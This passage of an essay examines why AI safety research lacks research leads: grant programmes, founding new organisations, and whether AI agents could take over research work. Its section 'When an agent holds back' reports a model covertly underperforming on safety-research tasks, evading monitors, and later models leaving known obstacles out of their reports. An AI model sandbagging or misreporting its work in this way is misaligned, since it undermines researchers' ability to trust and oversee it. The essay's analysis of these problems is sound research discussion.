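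Calls for proposals have become larger, but they still favour some subjects over others. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months in 21 research areas. The foundation said that it had leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and that the list was not meant to show the most important ones. The lead of the lie detector project would have done well, since one area was monitoring models through their internal numbers. But the foundation set a high bar for conceptual research and for entirely new agendas aimed at superintelligence, and advised applicants who had a choice to avoid both. It was also stricter about grants for new organisations than about other grants.

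This caution is understandable, because evaluators who don't know a subject can't easily tell an original idea from a bad one. But the caution also means that the researcher who complained about narrow calls would still have had grounds to complain.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded work further from the usual subjects. Its fund, *The Alignment Project*, gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026), the fund covered fields including economics, cryptography and cognitive science. OpenAI contributed to the fund, arguing that outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans.

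The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants, or about one for every 13 applications. The British government announced a second round in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August the institute had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, so a lead who had planned her year around the second round would have had to make new plans. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

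The first proposal was to support researchers regardless of what they work on, and none of these calls does that. Grantmakers do now look for promising people, but often to offer them ideas. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that he spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by suggesting research agendas to promising researchers. That should produce more leads who can run projects, but it won't help someone who wants to keep working on an unfashionable agenda.

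The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants since 2017, worth about $42,000 on average. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its managers wrote that they had other valuable work to do and that other funders had entered the field. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) introduced its successor, which has full-time staff, accepts applications at any time and usually gives less than $150,000. The new fund is more open than most about which subjects it will support, because its staff expect some of their best grants to go to projects they wouldn't have thought to request. They promise to be quick but have not yet committed to a specific timeline.

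A second replacement is Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders share evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that individuals and organisations can apply by answering four questions. Applications for the first round, worth about $20 million, closed on 23 August, and the organisers planned to make recommendations by about 23 October. That two-month wait would be shorter than the three months or more that the reader described.

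The length of grants has improved less. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy expected single projects to last between six months and two years. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academic science, offered one to three years in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). If a researcher needs seven years to work out an agenda, about as long as Olah took, and has an 80% chance of renewing each grant, she would need six renewals with one-year grants and have a 26% chance of getting them all. With three-year grants, she would need two renewals and have a 64% chance. A lead who knows these odds may reasonably choose a project that will look finished within a year.

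The department-style organisation hasn't appeared either, though parts of it have. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. It prioritised projects that rely heavily on AI and whose members would come in person. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* (2026) announced that the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The institute hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by that September. That could greatly help theoretical leads, who have had very few employers, but it won't offer a place to somebody with a new experimental agenda.

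### Founding an organisation to get a post

A lead who can't find a suitable post can create one by founding an organisation, as Hoogland and Gleave did. Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that many more people should try. He guessed that two to 20 times as many people could do useful work in AI safety as had places to do it. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher figure was for those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

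Existing organisations weren't growing fast enough to take these people, and Hobbhahn thought independent research suited only a few of them, since almost nobody with a family or an established career would accept the risk. He thought little would be lost if more than half of the new organisations failed, because their staff would have learned something and could apply elsewhere, and many of them would otherwise have contributed nothing. He suggested that funders offer a standard package of $250,000 to $500,000 for five people to work together for six months.

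He had heard the objection that the field lacked agendas and leads rather than organisations, and answered that people can learn to lead by doing it. He said he knew many people who had never led research but could already run an agenda for three to ten people. They could start without a great agenda, he said, by repeating and extending other people's work for a year, and their own ideas would come. To those who said mentors were the bottleneck, he replied that many capable mentors held comfortable jobs at large companies where they mentored few newcomers, and that fairly junior people could mentor too.

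Hobbhahn named two junior researchers whose work he would have backed with at least $500,000 for a year: Hoogland, shortly before Timaeus began, and the research lead of Cadenza Labs, a small group that was then looking for money. Hobbhahn evidently judged Hoogland well. But Murfet supplied much of Hoogland's agenda, so Hoogland's success doesn't show that five beginners would find an agenda within a year.

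Funders weren't ready for Hobbhahn's plan. Ajeya Cotra, then responsible for technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that she was the only person there who worked mainly on those grants. She added that new organisations with young founders often ran into complications, so the foundation demanded more of someone seeking money to start an organisation than of the same person seeking it for a doctorate or a career change.

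Two years later, Ryan Kidd of MATS made a broader case in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He reported that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, and applications to be a fellow even faster, while the number of researchers working in the field grew by 25%. At those rates, mentor applications would grow more than sevenfold in five years and the number of working researchers threefold. Kidd blamed the gap partly on the field admiring researchers more than people who build organisations, and partly on funders who had slowed the growth of young organisations. He wrote that if good ideas were the real limit, the field should fund more contests and more incubators like Refine. He acknowledged that, as a founder, he had an interest in his conclusion.

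### Do new founders know where to go?

Kidd's critics mostly agreed that the field could use more good founders, but they doubted that encouraging inexperienced people would produce them. A business with a bad product loses customers, but a safety nonprofit based on a mistaken view of the problem can carry on for years as long as a funder likes it, so its founder has to notice the mistake without help. One critic said that the best organisations came from people who had also written a great deal and worked out their own understanding of the problem. He expected many inexperienced founders to end up selling AI companies training material only vaguely related to safety.

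Another commenter pointed out that a founder constantly has to judge what is best, with no mentor to defer to and often no clear feedback. He thought most attempts to found interpretability organisations would fail, but he didn't object to an inexperienced founder who had an experienced partner. Someone then asked whether Apollo Research had anyone highly experienced when it started. The question is reasonable, but a few successes can't show how often beginners succeed without a count of the failures.

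Kidd replied that founders should discuss their plans widely, but that they need not publish original research to do so. He made an exception for research organisations, whose founders he said should often lead the papers. This is a large concession, because if a new research organisation needs a founder who can lead research, a campaign for more founders will soon be limited by the shortage of leads it was meant to relieve.

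Hobbhahn's idea of starting with other people's agendas partly avoids this. Five people need less judgement to repeat published experiments than to set a new direction, and one of them may become a good lead. In the meantime, though, they would add places for contributors but no new agendas. The critics' objection therefore applies most strongly to inexperienced founders who want to do something entirely new, whom existing employers are also least willing to hire.

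Coefficient Giving has since become much keener on founders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Luke Muehlhauser wrote that it and other funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. According to *Open Thread 451*, the project offers up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, and more to teams with a strong record. The $2 million maximum is at least four times Hobbhahn's package.

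Researchers who say they can't get funding and funders who say they can't find good applications may both be right, because funders may want different work from what researchers propose. Muehlhauser's examples of neglected work included policy advice in countries that other projects had overlooked, better specifications of how models should behave, and software for information security. A lead with a new theory of how models learn isn't offering any of these. Project Tailwind also lists specific ideas, so a founder who wants to build one of them has an easier start than one who has to argue for an idea that isn't on the list.

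Grantmakers have little time for such explanations. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million, and possibly more than $100 million, in the first year. A grantmaker who spent a week on each $50,000 application would award less than a tenth of $30 million in a year. The obvious way to keep up is to make large grants to familiar kinds of project.

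### Too few people and too few places

The field seems to lack both research leads and places for them. Hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that they couldn't find enough people able to supervise others, and Muehlhauser described a similar lack of founders. But if people were the only shortage, a lead with a good record would easily find a post, whatever her agenda. Small organisations had no use for a second originator, and at least one working lead was ready to give up. MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Some of those it rejected may have been poor mentors, but some could probably have led a team.

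So the low demand for new agendas doesn't refute the shortage of leads, because it mostly affects different people. A lead willing to supervise work within an existing agenda should have little trouble finding a post. People with their own agenda lack places to pursue it, unless they have a strong record or can found an organisation. Much of the evidence for this lack of places dates from 2023 and 2024, and the problem has probably eased since, because money for founders has grown so quickly. It has eased least for researchers who need several years and can't yet show much, a position most founders of the field's existing agendas were once in.

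That weakens the case for training many more people to develop new agendas unless someone is also willing to support them afterwards. Choosing whom to support would be much harder than paying them. At $150,000 a year each, funding ten researchers to work on their own agendas for five years would cost $7.5 million, less than half of one per cent of what funders expected to give in 2026.

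## Will AI research agents ease the shortage?

By 2031, when a five-year research agenda started in 2026 would end, AI agents may do much of the work that a research team would do today. An agent is an AI model that works on a task alone for hours, writing code, running it and reacting to the results. Agents could raise or lower the demand for research leads. If they only carry out experiments, people still have to choose them and check the results, so each lead becomes more valuable. If agents also choose experiments well, any group with enough computing power can have as much good judgement as it wants, and the shortage ends.

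In a hypothetical case, a lead spends three weeks on each project choosing the question, interpreting results and checking the work, and a contributor spends six months carrying it out. With five contributors, she finishes ten projects a year, which take up 30 of her 48 working weeks. If agents could do the contributors' part almost instantly and for almost nothing, she could finish 16 projects before running out of time. Adding a second lead would then double the output, but adding a contributor would not increase it. If agents also cut her own part from three weeks to three days, she could finish 80 projects a year, and 100 leads could finish 8,000. The field would then probably be limited by computing power or a lack of worthwhile questions before it was limited by the number of leads.

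### What agents can do now

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on hard tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, agents would complete 50% of half-month pilots by about May 2027 and 50% of six-month projects by about June 2028, provided a computer could check the results.

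Agents do worse on the work researchers give them than they do in tests. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents inside the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them. Agents that can do 27 hours' work in a test may therefore fail about half the time on an afternoon's work at OpenAI.

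Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters should trust such figures over test scores, and that the gap between the two is growing every month. A lead planning next month's work should go by OpenAI's figures, but those are rising quickly too. In March 2026 the same success rates were 23% and 13%.

Agents also seem to be speeding up whole companies. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there, measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how solid the figure is (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Epoch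 AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found faster progress, but mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies can easily train models on those subjects because software can check the answers.

### What employers expect

Employers mostly expect agents to make leads more valuable. In the late-2025 interviews, they told MATS that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work. They expected to put more weight on research taste and the ability to direct AI systems, which is why most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to gain value within two years. Some interviewees suggested that new agendas, combined with automated experiments, could speed up safety research as a whole.

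The same employers were still mainly hiring Iterators. They may have been slow to act on their own forecast, or may have thought two years was too far away to affect this year's hiring. Either way, a newcomer who trained as a Connector because of the forecast would be relying on jobs that didn't yet exist.

So far, staffing hasn't fallen as agents have become more capable. OpenAI recorded 77% more human working time on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, through both new hires and transfers from other teams. Yet its researchers value agents highly. When the company asked what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%, or two people for a lead with five contributors. People may give up colleagues more readily in a hypothetical question than in practice, but the answer fits the forecast that employers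 gave MATS.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Other sciences offer early evidence of what happens when some parts of research speed up more than others. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

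The growing backlog suggests that these scientists have enough ideas and too little capacity to test them. If ideas were scarce, working faster would use up the backlog. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. Nearly half of those who saved time with AI used more than a quarter of the saved time to check its work.

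But Codreanu and his colleagues didn't study how good the waiting hypotheses were. He suspects that most are plausible enough to investigate. A lab with 500 plausible hypotheses and room to test 20 needs someone who can pick the right 20, which is a lead's job. So the backlog could come from a shortage of testing, a shortage of filtering, or both, and the survey can't show which.

Testing a hypothesis should be easier in AI safety than in most sciences. A chemist may have to wait for a laboratory, but most empirical safety experiments run entirely on computers, so an agent can do the whole experiment. For this reason, Codreanu expects AI to speed up computational fields most. Agents could also work through the backlog of experiments at the largest companies' safety teams.

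Computing power could then become the limit, especially for small groups. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. A $150,000 grant, about the most the Transformative AI Fund usually gives, would pay for 62 days of that use if it were spent on nothing else. A lead outside the big companies can't try every idea, so she still gains a great deal from choosing the right ones to test.

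In the same survey, many scientists said that AI had made their field more ambitious, yet about half said that it encouraged less risky projects in their own work. AI helps most with tasks that people already know how to describe and check. If safety researchers respond the same way, they will finish many more projects within existing agendas but start few new agendas.

### Can AI models choose well?

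AI models can easily produce research ideas that experts like. Si, Yang and Hashimoto found in 2024 that reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a follow-up a year later, researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. A research lead choosing from the written proposals would have picked too many of the AI ideas.

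The model in that study is now old, but METR got a mixed result with newer ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six AI models each worked alone, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and METR estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle but many weren't very original. The human contributors had also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so they didn't set a very high standard. The companies behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have since released stronger models.

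Models may be more useful for judging ideas than for proposing them. The system that Wen and colleagues trained on past results beat the human experts at picking the better of two published ideas. Suppose each idea has a 20% chance of success and, when only one of a pair would work, the system picks it 64% of the time, as it did in their test. Using the system to choose between two ideas then raises the success rate to 24%. A human expert would soon tire of making such comparisons, but a model can make thousands. If it runs a knockout contest among 16 ideas, the winner has a 42% chance of success. That is slightly higher than the success rate of the lead in the earlier example, who doubled hers through better taste.

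The calculation assumes that the judge makes independent mistakes in each round. A judge that always overrates complicated ideas will tend to pick the most complicated one. The contest also needs 16 ideas that differ from each other. When Si and colleagues had their model write 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 weren't duplicates. The judge also learned only to predict which method would score higher on a standard test, so it could help a lead decide whether the lie detector would work, but not whether any company would use it.

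Two tests in METR's November update come closest to a lead's work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the first, AI models designed new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An AI that replaced a lead would need the first skill to turn a vague worry into an agenda and the second for theoretical work.

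The weakness may not last. METR called newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. A lead could therefore have little warning before agents become good at designing tests, or could wait years for an improvement that seems close.

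In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat the exercise with better models. The gap can grow even as agents improve at both kinds of task, if they improve faster on the checkable ones.

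AI agents may ease part of the work of a theoretical lead. Mathematics is one of the subjects in which Epoch AI found faster progress, and a computer can check a formal proof. A lead can now reasonably hope that an agent will prove a theorem for her, or find a counterexample that saves her a year of work. She still has to decide which theorems would be relevant to a dangerous AI system, which a proof checker can't determine.

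Scientists already divide the work in roughly this way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. While exploring a field, the scientists often asked the AI what they might investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they had usually brought it themselves and wanted the AI to refine or criticise it. However, the scientists may not yet have been using all that models can do, and they came from seven fields, most of them far from AI safety.

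For now, agents do much more of a contributor's work than of a lead's. They are becoming useful for generating ideas and predicting which will work. The evidence is weakest that they can judge what would matter, and in safety research there is a further reason for caution about that ability.

### When an agent holds back

Like researchers in other fields, safety researchers who use AI agents have to worry about mistakes, but they also have to consider whether the agent is holding back. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks that looked like safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks that looked like AI capabilities research, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The model often did less without telling the user, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed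 to detect this.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to obstruct safety research as a strategy. The simplest explanation was that safety researchers often build things that look harmful, such as a model that evades its monitors, and Astra was apparently too cautious to help. An open refusal would at least have made this clear to the researchers.

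An agent's motive for holding back makes little difference to a lead deciding whether to drop an idea. Suppose she thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being sound. A willing agent would get a sound idea to work 80% of the time and would never get an unsound one to work. After one failure, she should put the chance that the idea is sound at 17%, and she might reasonably move on. If the agent is holding back and gets a sound idea to work only 50% of the time, the chance after one failure is 33%. If she moves on without knowing this, the share of sound ideas among those she drops will be twice as high.

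She can protect herself by giving the task to a second model. If a willing agent also fails, and for unrelated reasons, the chance falls to 9%. Researchers at OpenAI discovered the value of this by accident when a project on sabotage by AI models, stuck for days with Astra, moved quickly after they switched to another model. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap between the two kinds of task.

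This protection works because people can check whether the code runs. OpenAI could measure the gap only because it had written a list of graded items and built two versions of each task that differed in little more than names and comments. Nobody has such a list for judging which research agenda to pursue. If a model gave slightly less insightful advice about safety than about other subjects, or steered researchers away from topics it tended to avoid, the bias would be hard to detect. Asking several models helps less here, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models may share the same biases.

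Later models haven't removed the worry. In OpenAI's own tests, its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Agents could end a shortage of leads in most sciences once they chose well, but in AI safety people would also need good grounds to believe that the agents were choosing honestly. Finding those grounds is one of the main problems the field needs leads to work on.

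### Directing agents

With agents, the lead of the lie detector project might spend an afternoon writing two pages that explain what the detector should catch, which statements to test it on, and which result would make her give up. Three agents could each build a version overnight. In the morning she would have three reports, and the best detector might be right 97% of the time.

She doesn't believe it yet. When she reads 50 of the test statements herself, she notices that nearly all the false ones are longer than the true ones, so the detector may be measuring length. She has an agent match the lengths, and accuracy falls to 71%. She then has to decide whether 71% is worth pursuing, and whether to spend the next day on stories, quotations or something else. In a team of people, a good contributor would probably have noticed the problem with length before she saw the original result.

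This kind of checking matters a lot. In METR's contest, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both seemed to speed up training, but careful checks showed that their gains were random noise. Hiring managers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because senior engineers recognise badly designed code and send it back. Junior engineers often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

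If an agent's work takes longer to check than a trusted colleague's, the extra time can cancel most of the gain from using agents. The lead in the invented example could finish 10 projects a year with her five contributors, or 16 with fast agents if each project took three weeks of her time. If each took four weeks, she would finish only 12. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for science funders.

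A lead who directs agents needs less skill with people. Mid-sized organisations turn down some researchers who have strong vision but are bad at compromise. With agents, such a researcher could now run a fairly large programme almost alone. Agents may therefore ease the shortage of people who can supervise a team sooner than the shortage of those who know what it should do.

### Who trains the next leads?

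Most routes to becoming a lead begin with the work that agents are taking over, including the varied projects where Gleave expects newcomers to learn judgement. If employers stop hiring juniors, they will save money for a few years but then have nobody who has learned to replace their leads.

In the earlier example of a growing field, the number of leads grew by about 8% a year. If agents halved the number of juniors, growth would fall to just under 5%. But agents might also make training faster. If they let a researcher test an idea every month, she would see 60 outcomes instead of ten in five years. If that halved the time it takes to become a lead, growth would rise to about 9%, even with half as many juniors.

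Whether AI research agents would ease the shortage depends on what people learn from experiments that someone else carries out. The people Jaffe and Sherburn recruited directed an agent successfully without writing any code, but they were already experts. A beginner who has never built a dataset may not think to check whether the false statements are longer than the true ones. She could perhaps learn to make such checks by predicting every result before the agent reports it, reading the raw data, and rebuilding one experiment in five by hand.

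Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, advised them to build skills that complement AI, along with taste and judgement. This is sensible advice for someone who already has a job in which to build them, but employers have less reason to provide such jobs than they used to. A junior researcher used to run experiments while the lead taught her, and that work covered the expense of training her. When an agent runs the experiments for less money, teaching her becomes purely an expense, and she may leave for a competitor as soon as she is good at the work.

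Fellowships and universities depend less on a trainee's output, so more of the training may fall to them. They could also change what they ask of trainees. A MATS fellow with good agents might finish four small projects in three months instead of one, and choose the last two herself. Her mentor would then have seen how she makes some decisions alone, which employers say they can rarely judge from a single project.
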